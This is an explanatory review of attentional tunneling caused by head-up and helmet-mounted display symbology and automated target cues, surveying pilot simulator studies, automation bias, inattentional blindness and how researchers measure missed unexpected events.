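# Attentional tunneling caused by automated target cues and head-up overlays

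## What attentional tunneling is and how displays mark targets

Attentional tunneling means focusing on one display, object or task for too long and missing important events elsewhere. Much of the research comes from aviation, but the problem can arise wherever a display lays symbols over a scene or a machine points out suspected targets. A soldier searching hilly ground, for example, may follow an arrow on a helmet display to an ordinary target and overlook an unmarked nuclear device in the same landscape. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) simulated that search in a virtual-reality room. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew attention away from the device, even though the instructions gave it top priority. Something similar could happen when software draws boxes around suspected targets on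 a weapon system's video and the operator must also notice people or vehicles without a box.

Older papers call attentional tunneling "cognitive tunneling" or "cognitive capture". In the usual definition, from Wickens's *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (2005), a person attends to a channel of information, a diagnosis or a goal for "longer than optimal, given the expected cost of neglecting events on other channels", or of neglecting other diagnoses and tasks. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes this definition. A 2009 article on pilots by Wickens and Alexander also tied tunneling to managing and prioritizing tasks poorly. The definition does not require an overlay, or even a display. For example, in the Eastern Airlines accident of 1972, the crew were preoccupied with a landing-gear problem and ignored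 auditory warnings about their descent.

Judging that someone attended to something for "longer than optimal" requires a standard for how they should have divided their attention. Looking at one thing means neglecting others, so even an observer who divided attention perfectly would miss some rare events. The standard has to combine how often something worth seeing occurs in each place with how much missing it would matter. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) uses a model of visual scanning that includes both. In the model, people look where they expect events (expectancy) and where missing one would matter (value). Conspicuous events also attract their gaze (salience), and the work of moving attention makes them less likely to shift it (effort). Expectancy and value are good reasons to look somewhere, but salience and effort can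 lead people to look elsewhere, such as at a bright symbol in the middle of the view, which is conspicuous and takes little effort to look at.

Suppose the unmarked part of a scene produces a reportable event one-tenth as often as the marked spot, but missing one there does fifty times as much harm. The expected harm from neglecting the unmarked part is then five times that from neglecting the marked spot. By this standard, an operator who keeps their attention on the marked spot is tunneling, even though most events occur there.

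Real figures of this kind are rarely available, so experimenters tend to set the standard through their instructions. Yeh and colleagues told their subjects that reporting the nuclear device took precedence over everything else. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, gave people a routine object to find and told them that an occasional explosive device should always come first. Begault and colleagues instead had participants memorize sequences on a touchpad while listening for a call sign in a stream of spoken numbers. They gave positive feedback only on the touchpad task and defined tunneling as a significant drop in the number of call signs detected. This probably does not meet the 2005 definition, because the feedback had suggested to participants that the touchpad task was the one that counted.

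### Displays, symbols and cues

A head-up display (HUD) is a transparent display fixed in front of the user, typically a pilot, that overlays symbols on the outside view. A helmet-mounted display (HMD) does the same from the wearer's head, so the symbols are available wherever the wearer looks. Augmented-reality headsets are displays of this kind. The numbers, lines and icons on either display are called its symbology. A pilot who reads airspeed from an instrument panel has to look down and then refocus on the distance, which can take up to four seconds by one estimate that Yeh and colleagues cite. Designers put symbols in the forward view because this shortens the scan, and optics that make the symbols appear as far away as the horizon remove the need to refocus. However, every added symbol clutters the scene that the user also needs to see. Headsets also have a narrow field of view, which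 Warden puts at 30 to 43 degrees for typical augmented-reality models, so much of a large scene lies outside it at any moment.

A target cue is any mark a system uses to point to a suspected target. It may be an arrow, a reticle (an aiming mark), a highlight around the object's outline, or a bounding box (a rectangle that software draws around an object it has detected in an image). Cues differ in how much information they give. An arrow at the edge of the view gives a direction, while a highlight gives an exact position but works only when the object is in the field of view. Warden also tested a small map of the scene and an icon that shows what the target looks like but not where it is.

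Cues also differ in what they stay attached to. World-referenced symbols stay on an object in the scene as the head or the aircraft turns, while screen-referenced symbols keep their place on the display wherever the user looks. A bounding box that follows a vehicle through a video counts as world-referenced because it stays on the object. Yeh and colleagues built both versions of one cue, an arrow that turned into a lock-on reticle once the target came into the forward view. The world-referenced reticle lay over the target, while the screen-referenced one appeared in the center of the view, where the arrow had been, and the user still had to connect it with something in the terrain. Many real displays mix the two. *Attentional Tunneling in Pilots During a Visual Tracking Task* (Van der Burg, Ledegang and colleagues, 2024) describes the helmet display of the F-35 fighter, which fixes an aiming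 cross to the head, the horizon line and ground targets to the earth, and airspeed and altitude to the aircraft. The two papers use the term "head-slaved" differently. Yeh and colleagues use it for world-referenced symbols, which the system redraws as the head turns, while Van der Burg and colleagues use it for a circle that moves with the head.

### Three effects that can look alike

Someone using such a display might fail to report an important unmarked object for at least three reasons, and counting misses is not enough to tell which one applies.

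The overlay itself may have held the person's attention. This can happen without any target cue. For example, some pilots landing in a simulator with a head-up display failed to notice an aircraft blocking the runway. In *On the Go with AR* (Kim, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), people wearing augmented-reality headsets walked through an indoor space looking for twelve "gems", some physical and some virtual, with no indication of where the gems were. Participants were less aware of a conspicuous model of Godzilla when virtual content covered about two-thirds of the walls than when there were only a few virtual additions. Clutter can also block an object from view, so studies like this need to check that the object was in plain view.

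Van der Burg and colleagues measured how aiming with the head affected a second task, steering, rather than whether pilots missed objects. Eighteen military pilots kept a simulated aircraft level in cloud while turning their heads to hold a moving cross inside a circle. They made an average of 2.8 steering inputs in the wrong direction with no head aiming, 3.9 with a large circle, and 4.9 with a small one. Extra clutter on the display made no difference. The researchers suggest that tunneling explains the errors, but the ordinary difficulty of doing two things at once could also explain them.

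A cue can instead hold attention at the place it points to. The symbols may be few and easy to read, and the user may be looking through the display at the real scene, but at the wrong part of it. The nuclear-device experiment is the standard example. To separate this effect from tunneling on the overlay, an experimenter keeps the display the same and varies only whether it marks a target.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to rely on the absence of advice, without enough checking. It involves trust as well as attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, divides its results into errors of commission and errors of omission. A commission error occurs when the aid gives a false alarm, marking something that is not a target, and the operator accepts it. An omission error occurs when the aid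 misses a real target and the operator takes the lack of a mark to mean that nothing is there. The omission error resembles tunneling because in both cases an unmarked target goes unreported.

One way to distinguish tunneling from automation bias is to use an aid that people know never marks certain hazards. Warden imagines a car whose display marks pedestrians and other vehicles but whose software was never trained to recognize potholes. A driver who knows this has no reason to take the lack of a mark as evidence of a smooth road, so if the driver avoids a pedestrian but hits a pothole, trust in the display is a poor explanation. Likewise, the cues in Warden's experiments never marked the explosive devices, and the participants knew it. The routine objects allowed a test of commission errors, in which people follow a wrong cue. In a virtual-reality version of the search, for the two cue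 types that Warden compared on this point, participants made errors on 18 percent of trials when the cue was right and on about 59 percent when it marked the wrong object. Some of those errors may have come from people who distrusted the cue and then failed to find the right object, but Warden interprets the gap as a sign of at least some automation bias. Evidence for tunneling in the same experiment was weak.

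Tunneling is harder to separate from complacency in theory than in a well-designed experiment. Wickens lists complacency about automation among the conditions that produce tunneling, along with head-up location, compelling three-dimensional displays and the handling of faults. The 2010 review gives attention a central role in both complacency and bias. An operator who trusts a cue completely has little reason to look elsewhere, so trust can produce the narrow attention that an experimenter records as tunneling. Hanover College's *Attentional Resources Focused and Divided 3* notes that stress can also narrow attention, but the experiments on overlays and cues do not depend on stress.

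All three effects are closely related to inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible object because attention is engaged elsewhere. The classic demonstrations are the "selective looking" experiments that Ulric Neisser and colleagues ran in the 1970s. Viewers followed one of two ball games on superimposed videos, and only six of 28 reported a woman who walked through the picture with an open umbrella. People who watched without a task always saw her. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) repeated the test on 192 observers with either the umbrella woman or a person in a gorilla suit, and 46 percent noticed nothing unusual. The miss rate was 58 percent when the players were transparent and superimposed, as in Neisser's videos, and 33 percent when all the actors appeared in one ordinary film.

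The superimposed version is a fair analogue of tunneling on an overlay, since two layers of events share one line of sight and the viewer follows only one of them. Tunneling on a cued place may involve inattentional blindness, or the observer may simply miss the unmarked target by never turning toward it. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard (2025), in *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*, stress that where people look and what they attend to can differ, which is why crash investigators have a category for drivers who looked but failed to see. Automation bias need not involve inattentional blindness, since an operator can see an object clearly and still accept the wrong label for it.

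### How experimenters measure the effect

Most of the studies count how many of the targets present the observer reported (hits) and failed to report (misses). Many also record response time, but a missed target has no response time, so an average that leaves out misses will understate the problem. In Warden's virtual-reality experiment, for example, one response-time analysis excluded 14 participants because they had failed to find the explosive device on the relevant trials. The other common measure is a decline in performance on a competing task, such as the steering errors of the Dutch pilots.

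Whether people notice a critical event depends heavily on how much they expect it. Wickens and colleagues pooled 35 flight-simulator studies and separated surprising events, such as an obstruction on the last of a series of uneventful landings, from unexpected events that occurred after something else had already gone wrong in the session. Pilots missed 50 percent of the surprising events outside the window and 23 percent of the others. Expecting that something odd may happen does not fully protect people. In *But Did You See the Gorilla*, Simons describes a sequel to the famous gorilla video in which viewers who were watching for the gorilla overlooked other unexpected events.

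Begault and colleagues point out that researchers can, in practice, surprise the same person only so many times. An experiment that relies on real surprise may therefore get only one observation from each participant, and in a group of 16, each person changes the miss rate by more than six percentage points. Warden placed an explosive device in about one trial in six, which yields more data per person but means participants know to look for the device. The two designs measure somewhat different things, and a low miss rate in the second is weak evidence about how often people would miss a target that appears once in a career.

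A miss rate also means little on its own, since the target may simply have been hard to see. The comparison that isolates a cue's effect keeps the scene and the unmarked target the same and changes only whether something else in the scene carries a cue:

tunneling cost = (miss rate for the uncued target when another target is cued) − (miss rate for the same uncued target when nothing is cued)

Researchers test an overlay in the same way, by removing the display or moving the same information to a panel below the window. In the pooled flight studies, pilots missed 55 percent of truly surprising outside events when they flew with a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned route as a path to follow. They missed 26 percent without it, so only the 29-point difference can be attributed to the display.

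Finding more cued targets than uncued ones is not evidence of tunneling. If people find 90 percent of cued targets and 60 percent of uncued ones, the gap shows that cues help, and it would exist even if the cues took no attention away from the rest of the scene. The gap is larger still if the uncued target is also less expected. In Warden's virtual-reality data, for example, cueing the routine object greatly reduced errors on that object but not on the explosive device, and the statistical interaction was very strong. Tunneling would mean that people missed the device more often when the routine object was cued. That difference was not significant, and the data were consistent with anything from three percentage points fewer misses to 17 points more. Warden suspects that there were too few trials with a device to settle the question.

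The conditions also have to match in difficulty. *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025), a dissertation, varied how hard the task was and how eye-catching the display was in a multitasking test. The hard task produced more tunneling than the eye-catching display did, and the combination produced the most. If an overlay also makes the main task harder, the extra misses may come from the added work, and removing the symbols from the line of sight would not necessarily reduce them.

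## Pilots flying with head-up and helmet-mounted displays

The usual test of attentional tunneling in aviation is a simulated landing with an obstacle on the runway. A pilot who reads instruments on a panel may miss the obstacle because they are looking down. A HUD overlays the pilot's view of the runway, so a pilot who misses the obstacle while using one was probably facing it.

### A jet on the runway

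The best-known version is a NASA study, *Cognitive issues in head-up displays* (1980), by Fischer, Haines and Price. Eight commercial airline pilots flew approaches in a Boeing 727 simulator in low visibility, turbulence and wind shear, 18 with a HUD and 13 with conventional instruments. On some approaches the experimenters misaligned the HUD symbols with the outside scene or bent the radio beam that guides an aircraft to the runway. They also put a wide-body jet on the runway, apparently taxiing into position for takeoff.

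Pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond to the jet with the HUD and 1.75 seconds without it. Two pilots never saw the jet with the HUD. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, an aircraft covers about 170 meters in the extra 2.4 seconds. However, in every condition the pilots held their flight path better with the HUD than with the conventional instruments, vertically and from side to side.

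Eight pilots are too few to give a useful miss rate. Two misses out of eight is 25 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 65 percent, and the researchers applied no significance test to the obstacle result. The usable sample was even smaller because an experimenter pointed out the jet to two of the pilots, as Long (1994) notes in *Implications of Object vs. Space Based Theories of Attention*, a master's thesis supervised by Wickens. That left four valid trials with the HUD and two without. If the two averages rest on those six trials, one very slow response could account for most of the difference. The study shows that a qualified airline pilot using a HUD can fail to see a jet on the runway ahead, but it is weak evidence that the HUD was the cause.

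The two displays differed in format as well as position. The HUD combined its information in one computer-generated image focused at a distance, whereas a conventional panel has separate dials about a meter from the eyes. Fischer and colleagues themselves suspected that format affected the results. Late in the approach, pilots with the HUD got their most accurate guidance from the display, while pilots with the conventional panel got better guidance by looking out of the window and so had a reason to study the runway sooner. It is debatable whether following the best available guidance to a runway that had always been clear counts as tunneling.

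Other results from the same simulator suggest that the HUD did not always hold pilots' attention. *Head-up transition behavior of pilots with and without head-up display*, which seems to describe the same sessions, reports that seven of the eight pilots kept using the display after descending below the cloud. But when the bent beam had led them off course and the runway appeared in the wrong place, seven of the eight said that they abandoned the HUD and steered by what they saw outside. Boeing researchers ran a nearly identical test in 1983, and one of them, George Boucek, later said that pilots responded quickly to the real world once it became visible. A runway in the wrong place contradicts the display and disrupts the task the pilot is working on, but a pilot can keep following the guidance when there is a jet on the runway, because the jet changes nothing on the display.

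### Repeating the test with matched displays

Later experimenters tried to change only the position of the symbols. Larish and Wickens (1991), whose work Long summarizes, used two monitors, one 24 degrees above the other, with the same instrument format and optical distance. Pilots with the upper display responded faster to an expected master warning light, but more slowly to an unexpected wind-shear warning and to an aircraft on the runway. Competition between the symbols and the outside scene would not by itself explain the slower response to the wind-shear warning, which was inside the cockpit.

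The simulation was crude, so Wickens and two colleagues repeated it in 1993 with a wide, detailed outside view. Pilots took an average of 22.47 seconds to respond to the runway obstacle with the head-up symbols and 16.25 seconds with the head-down ones. The six-second gap was larger than the one in the 1980 study but not statistically reliable. Long suggests that the pilots found the obstacle ambiguous, which would explain the very long times and the wide variation between pilots.

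Long's own experiment is the most careful of the series, and is apparently the one that Wickens and Long published in 1995. Thirty-two licensed pilots, with between 70 and 4,250 hours of flying time, each flew 36 approaches over two sessions. The instruments and the outside scene shared one large screen three meters away, so the pilots didn't have to refocus between them. The symbols lay over the place where the runway would appear on half of the approaches, and 13 degrees lower, in a black area shaped like an instrument panel, on the rest. Half of the pilots had a world-referenced (or "conformal") runway outline that stayed on the real runway, while the other half had conventional course needles.

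Long varied the cloud base so that pilots never knew whether they would see the runway before they reached 200 feet, the height at which they had to either land or climb away. On the final approach, they came out of the cloud to find a clearly visible jetliner taxiing onto the runway. Long measured the time from leaving the cloud until the pilot applied full power and raised the nose to abandon the landing.

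Pilots with head-up symbols took longer (p < .04). This result comes from 25 pilots, after Long excluded seven. One had taken part in the 1991 experiment and was not surprised. The other six said they had seen the jet but waited to find out whether it would take off in time for them to land behind it. The recorded times therefore include time spent deciding as well as noticing, and Long had to rely on the pilots' own accounts to identify who had delayed on purpose.

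The head-up delay approached significance among pilots with course needles (p < .06) but was far from significant among those with the runway outline (p < .47). Long interprets this as a sign that world-referenced symbols trap attention less. However, the direct test of whether the two delays differed was not significant (p < .27), and with about six pilots in each combination of symbols and position, it had little chance of detecting a difference. Theories of how the eye groups objects predict such a difference, but this experiment does not establish it.

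Long also found that, before the runway came into view, pilots stayed closer to the correct path with the symbols head-up (p < .0001). Once they could see the runway, this advantage remained with the runway outline but not with the course needles, and pilots held their airspeed less accurately with the symbols head-up. All 16 pilots who used the outline preferred it head-up, as did 11 of the 16 who used the needles, even though pilots had just reacted more slowly, on average, to a jet in their path when the symbols were head-up. Pilots' preference for a display is therefore poor evidence that it is safe for rare events.

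*Issues and Knowledge Concerning the Use of Head-Up Displays in Air Transports*, a research review that Zuschlag and Hayashi (2003) wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration, cites a contrary result. In a 1997 experiment by Martin-Emerson and Wickens, pilots responded to unexpected outside events about as quickly with a HUD as with a head-down display, though the HUD was relatively uncluttered. Zuschlag and Hayashi also criticize much of the follow-up work for using events that pilots could more or less expect. The 1980 effect had appeared only for unexpected events, so a null result from such a study is little evidence against it.

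The most direct contrary evidence comes from real aircraft. Richard Newman, whose company tested a HUD for the FAA, told Long about flights in a Beechcraft King Air in which only the left-hand pilot had a HUD. The testers arranged for an obstruction on the runway during some approaches and recorded when each pilot noticed it. The pilots with the HUD noticed it first, and the difference was statistically significant. The company kept the details confidential, so outsiders cannot check how surprising the obstruction was. The comparison also has a flaw that the simulator studies avoid, because the left-hand pilots were flying the aircraft. If the right-hand pilots were only monitoring, they had less reason to watch the runway closely. Even so, Long took the result seriously. In a simulator, the symbols and the scene are both computer graphics with similar texture and brightness, so pilots may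 find them harder to tell apart than translucent green symbols in front of a real runway.

### Events that pilots expect

A HUD tends to help when pilots know what they are looking for. Wickens and Ververs (1998), in *Allocation of Attention With Head-Up Displays*, studied level flight, where a pilot has to watch for other aircraft while following instructions about heading, speed and altitude. In their first experiment, twenty pilots pressed a button whenever another aircraft appeared ahead. They detected the aircraft better with the symbols head-up than head-down, even though the aircraft always appeared behind the symbols when these were head-up.

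In the first experiment, pilots were worse at noticing new instructions on the display when using the head-up display (HUD), which Wickens and Ververs attribute to low contrast. The symbols were at least 80 times as bright as their background on the black head-down panel, but only 1.06 to 1.35 times as bright in the head-up position in clear weather. Their second experiment used a better simulator and equalized the contrast. Pilots then flew equally well with either display and detected both the other aircraft and the new instructions better with the HUD. The poor result for instructions in the first experiment had come from faint symbols, but it could have been mistaken for an effect of attention.

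Pilots had much more practice in this task than in the runway tests. The first experiment was designed so that each pilot met the other aircraft 72 times, with some event every 5 to 30 seconds. After the first few encounters, the pilots had good reason to keep checking the sky. Long's pilots met only one jetliner, after 35 approaches without one.

When Wickens and Ververs added information to the display, pilots became worse at noticing even these expected events, both the other aircraft and the new instructions. This also happened with the head-down display, where the added symbols could not have hidden anything outside, so part of the decline must come from the time or effort that people spend on a busier display. Dimming the added symbols made the decline smaller for aircraft in the sky. Wickens and Ververs also describe a military accident in which a pilot failed to see a barrier on a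 runway. The investigators thought that an overly bright HUD crowded with symbols had probably held the pilot's attention, and they named the HUD as a contributing factor.

Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that had shown equivalent information head-up and head-down. Pilots performed better with the HUD on most tasks. It had no advantage for holding a course in level flight, and pilots were worse with it at detecting events during the final approach to landing, but only when the events were entirely unexpected. World-referenced symbols produced better results than other symbols. This pattern fits the individual experiments well, and it means that averaging over all events would hide the HUD's cost.

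### How large the cost is

The clearest figures for missed events come from Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*. They pooled the hits and misses from 26 papers on pilots who faced a rare, unexpected event, such as a warning light or an aircraft on the runway. One miss in five in one study and 30 in 50 in another would count as 31 in 55. Pilots missed 32 percent of the events, although all were clearly visible. The table gives the miss rates with and without two kinds of display.

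| Display and event | Missed with the display | Missed without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUD, all events | 39% | 31% | +8 points |
| HUD, events outside the window | 36% | 27% | +9 points |
| HUD, events inside the cockpit | 46% | 51% | −5 points (not significant) |
| Highway in the sky, events outside | 45% | 22% | +23 points |
| Highway in the sky, first outside event only | 55% | 33% | +22 points |

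The HUD figures come from only six studies. The nine-point HUD disadvantage for outside events was statistically significant, but the reported test implies a confidence interval of roughly one to 17 points, even if every observation was independent. The pooling also does not account for differences between the studies. For example, Hooey and colleagues note that studies with a HUD might on average have used more experienced pilots. Many of the studies also tested pilots flying alone, whereas an airline cockpit has a second pilot who can also watch for outside events.

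It is unclear from these numbers whether the HUD hurts only when an event comes as a complete surprise, because the HUD rows combine the first such event in a session with later ones. Pilots missed 50 percent of first outside events and 23 percent of later ones, a gap three times as large as the one associated with the HUD. They missed 41 percent of events inside the cockpit, whether or not the event was the first. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots bring expectations from real flying, where warnings on the panel are fairly ordinary but obstacles on the runway are not.

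In all ten "highway in the sky" studies, the path that the pilot followed appeared on the panel, not in the outside view. (A slightly different set of studies gave the 55 and 26 percent quoted earlier for this display.) This display impaired performance more than twice as much as the HUD did. Some of the impairment must come from pilots spending more time looking down, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, moving an absorbing display out of the line of sight evidently does not protect against tunneling. Hooey and colleagues propose instead that when one pilot uses either kind of display, the other should keep looking out of the window.

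Zuschlag and Hayashi could not find enough agreement to recommend a way of preventing tunneling. As interim advice, they told certifiers to be wary of HUDs in which the area below the horizon, where the runway appears during a landing, contains many symbols that have no counterpart in the outside scene. To limit clutter in general, they also recommended keeping at least the central ten degrees of the display as clear as possible.

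### Watching while the automation flies

A pilot can also miss a runway obstacle when an autopilot does the flying. Automation frees attention that the pilot could spend on the runway, but it also removes much of the reason to stay alert. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, compared the two effects using data from a NASA laboratory. Sixty people took part in a simulated landing with full automation, partial automation or manual control, and the main measure was whether they noticed a truck that the experimenters had put on the runway. Kennedy used only the first of each person's three such flights, so that the truck came as a surprise.

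People with partial automation were the least likely to miss the truck, while those with full automation did not differ significantly from those who flew by hand. Reported workload rose steadily from full automation through partial automation to manual control. This suggests that people miss things both when they have too much to do and when they have too little. The evidence that a moderate workload is best is modest, though. The 60 participants were split into three groups of about 20, and the lack of a significant difference between full automation and manual control does not show that the two are equal.

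Kennedy also measured pupil width, which tends to increase with mental effort. People who reported a higher workload had wider pupils, and people with wider pupils were more likely to notice the truck. However, the manual group reported the highest workload but was not the best at noticing it. Effort seems to help people notice things, as long as flying does not use it all up. Kennedy hopes eye trackers could one day warn when an operator is likely to miss something. Tracking gaze alone is unlikely to be enough, because in earlier studies people who missed an unexpected object had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it.

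The simulator showed the outside view and a separate flight display, so this experiment does not measure how much an overlay impairs performance. It is still relevant because pilots steered by hand in almost every HUD study, and the size of the HUD effect may not be the same for someone supervising software.

### Aiming with the head

Helmet-mounted displays have received far less testing of this kind. Interest in them now extends to civil flying, and a 2025 literature review for the FAA collected research on head-worn displays to inform recommendations for their use. Pilots only have to look through a fixed HUD, but with a helmet display they may also have to point their head at something and hold it there. Van der Burg and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to isolate that demand, and found that military pilots made more steering errors when they also had to aim.

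Each of their 18 pilots flew six runs, with a small aiming circle, a large one or none, and with or without clutter. The small circle was 1.5 degrees across, about the precision needed to aim a weapon with the helmet. The large one was 30 degrees across, the full width of the display, so the pilot only had to keep the moving cross somewhere in view. A run lasted 132 seconds. For the first minute, the simulated aircraft rolled gently and randomly from side to side, and the pilot had to keep the wings level. It then rolled steadily to one side for 12 seconds, so slowly that the inner ear would barely have sensed it in real flight. In the last minute, the random rolling returned at three times its earlier strength.

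The slow roll in the middle comes closest to a missed event. With no aiming, pilots let the aircraft tilt by an average of 11.4 degrees before they corrected it. This rose to 17.9 degrees with the small circle. The average with the large circle was 14.3 degrees, which did not differ significantly from either. Six of the 18 pilots steered the wrong way during the roll with no aiming, compared with 11 with the large circle and 14 with the small one. In cloud, a pilot who notices a roll late and then makes it worse risks spatial disorientation, a false sense of which way is up. Van der Burg and colleagues designed the test with that danger in mind.

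The pilots partly sensed the problem. Without clutter, they rated their awareness of the aircraft's roll at 97 out of 100 with no aiming, 80 with the large circle and 64 with the small one. The result for the large circle is more surprising because the task was so easy. Pilots kept the cross inside it almost all the time, yet they steered less accurately over the whole run than when they had nothing to aim at. Having to keep anything in view with the head seems to take a little attention.

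It is less clear whether this was tunneling. When the aircraft rolled more violently, the pilots also became less accurate with the small circle, whereas aiming should have stayed accurate if it had captured their attention completely. Every pilot reported that the sudden roll pulled attention away from aiming and back to flying. They had treated the two tasks as about equally important, and both got worse, which looks more like two tasks sharing limited attention than like aiming capturing all of it. The pilots may also have steered the wrong way because they sometimes had to turn their head in one direction to follow the cross while moving the stick in the other, and people easily confuse opposing movements.

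The clutter that did not affect performance consisted of about 54 small crosses similar to the target in size, color and brightness. Half were fixed relative to the pilot's head and half relative to the aircraft. The pilots still found the clutter irritating, especially when they had to aim. Van der Burg and colleagues think that the target stood out because it moved unpredictably and the other symbols did not, so pilots could follow it without sorting through the rest. The result therefore does not contradict Wickens and Ververs, whose clutter was information that a pilot might want to read and whose pilots had to detect things they were not already following. The Dutch pilots also saw only an artificial horizon on a plain gray background, with no outside scene to search, so the experiment could not show whether clutter or head aiming makes a pilot miss an aircraft or a vehicle that no symbol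 marks.

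## Why overlaid symbols and the scene behind them compete for attention

In the landing studies, some pilots looking through a HUD failed to notice a jet on the runway, even though the symbols and the runway were both in view. The four main explanations for this have different implications for what a designer could do to help.

The simplest explanation is that the eye focuses at the wrong distance. A HUD's optics make the symbols appear far away, but scratches or dirt on the glass may draw the eye's focus closer. Stanley Roscoe, an aviation psychologist, argued that the eye then focuses too near and the scene blurs. If so, the problem should disappear when the symbols and the scene are at the same distance. However, Long's pilots saw both on one screen and still reacted more slowly with the symbols head-up. Sanford, Foyle and colleagues (1993), in *Head-Up Displays*, also cite a 1991 study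 that found no shift in focus when people used HUD symbols. Poor focus might add to the problem in a real cockpit, but it cannot explain the results from a single screen.

Clutter is another possible explanation. Symbols may cover part of the scene or make nearby details harder to see. This should happen whether or not the person is using the symbols, so a meaningless number should interfere with seeing the scene as much as a useful one in the same place.

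The other two explanations concern attention itself. In space-based accounts, attention works like a spotlight on one region of the view. People can take in two things together if both fall within that region, so symbols should compete less with the scene when they are close to the relevant part of it. In object-based accounts, the visual system first groups elements that look alike or move together, and attention then selects a group. HUD symbols typically share a color and stay still on the display while the outside scene streams past, so they would form one group and the scene another. Placing the symbols closer to the relevant part of the scene should then make little difference, but making them move with the scene should help.

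Object-based accounts also imply that an irrelevant element of an attended object will "attract—and waste—its share of attention", as Kahneman and Henik wrote in 1981 (quoted in *Is Object Based Attention Mandatory*, Yeari and Goldsmith, 2010).

Both accounts may be partly right. Goldsmith and Yeari (2003) describe a 1994 experiment by Egly, Driver and Rafal in which a cue marked one end of a rectangle. People detected a target fastest at the cued spot, which fits the spotlight account. When the target appeared elsewhere, they were faster if it was on the same rectangle than if it was equally far away on another one. Law and Abrams, in *Object-based selection within and beyond the focus of spatial attention*, found that the advantage for a single object remained even when cues directed attention to one part of the display. Not everyone accepts that the advantage is general. Machine Design's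 *Cockpit design flawed* reports that Davis, a Cambridge researcher, found that people can sometimes process information more efficiently when it belongs to separate objects.

### Switching between the display and the runway

*Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays* (McCann, Foyle and Johnston, 1993), one of a series of studies from NASA's Ames Research Center, measured how long it takes to move attention between a head-up display (HUD) and a runway. Twenty students watched a yellow runway approach on a computer screen, with a stationary blue HUD drawn over it, but did not have to fly. A three-letter cue then appeared, on the HUD for half of the session and on the runway for the other half. "IFR", for instrument flight rules, told the students to search the HUD, and "VFR", for visual flight rules, to search the runway. A quarter of a second later, three shapes appeared on the HUD and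 three on the runway. Each set contained either a diamond, which meant the landing could continue, or a stop sign, which meant it could not. The students pressed one of two keys to report which of these was in the set they had been told to search.

Responses typically took between 1.2 and 1.5 seconds. Students responded 63 milliseconds slower to a target on the HUD when the cue had appeared on the runway instead of the HUD, and 148 milliseconds slower to a target on the runway when the cue had appeared on the HUD instead of the runway. The distance between cue and shapes was about the same in all cases, so the extra time seems to come from switching attention between the HUD and the runway.

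The shapes that students were supposed to ignore provided another test. If students paid any attention to an irrelevant stop sign, it should have slowed their response to a relevant diamond. Conflicting shapes slowed responses by 33 milliseconds when students had read the cue in one group and then searched the other. When the cue and the target were in the same group, a conflicting shape in the other group had almost no effect. The difference between these two effects narrowly missed significance for response times (p < .06) but was significant for errors.

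Jarmasz's doctoral thesis, *Objects, Pilots, and the Act of Attending* (2003), suggests another reason for the delays. Letters that appear suddenly draw attention to their own location within about a tenth of a second, but their meaning takes three-tenths of a second or longer to direct attention. When "VFR" appeared on the HUD, it drew attention to its own location while its meaning directed attention elsewhere. That conflict could slow people down even if the HUD and the runway were not separate objects. The HUD shapes were also higher on the screen than the runway shapes, so switching between the two groups also meant moving attention to a different part of the screen.

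The conflict between the cue's location and its meaning is probably not the whole explanation. *Scene-linked Symbology to Improve Situation Awareness* (McCann and Foyle, 1995) reports a follow-up experiment in which drawing the HUD and the runway in the same color barely changed the delay, but freezing the runway so that neither moved halved it. The cue's location and meaning conflicted just as much when the runway was frozen, so the conflict cannot explain the half that disappeared. It might explain the rest, as might the difference in perspective between upright HUD symbols and shapes lying flat on a runway.

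A delay of 148 milliseconds is much shorter than the extra 2.4 seconds that pilots took in the 1980 runway study. McCann and colleagues expect switching to take longer in a real cockpit, where pilots are busy flying and don't know when they will need to switch. But slower switching doesn't explain why a pilot would never see the jet, since that pilot has failed to switch at all. The experiment helps explain why people have trouble watching the display and the scene at once, but not why they sometimes stay with the display for so long.

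### An altitude readout that makes steering worse

Other Ames experiments had people steer continuously, so anyone who neglected the scene would drift off course. These experiments built on a 1989 study by Brickner, in which people steered a simulated helicopter around pylons while trying to stay at 100 feet. With a digital altitude readout overlaid on the scene, they held their altitude better but hit more pylons.

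Foyle, McCann and colleagues (1993), in *Attentional Effects with Superimposed Symbology*, used a similar task to compare the spotlight and object-based accounts. Fourteen men followed a winding line of small pyramids on the ground at 100 feet, while simulated wind pushed them off course. The altitude readout was directly over the path, about 8 degrees of visual angle away, about 16 degrees away, or absent. (Sanford and colleagues describe the same experiment.) The score for each task was the root mean square error, which gives large deviations extra weight:

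RMS error = √(average of the squared deviations from the path, or from 100 feet)

The readout improved altitude keeping equally in all three positions, but it made path following worse only when it lay directly over the path (p < .001). If attention worked like a spotlight, the readout and the path should have competed least when they were together. The result also contradicts the simplest object-based account, since the readout was a separate object from the ground wherever it appeared. Foyle and colleagues suggest that having to move the eyes between the readout and the path breaks the tunneling. They proposed this after seeing the results, and they did not record eye movements.

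They also tested clutter, with 30 men in three groups. One group saw the altitude readout over the path, while the other two saw a compass heading or a fixed number there and were told to ignore it. Only the altitude readout made path following worse, so the overlaid number did harm only when people were using it, not just by covering part of the path.

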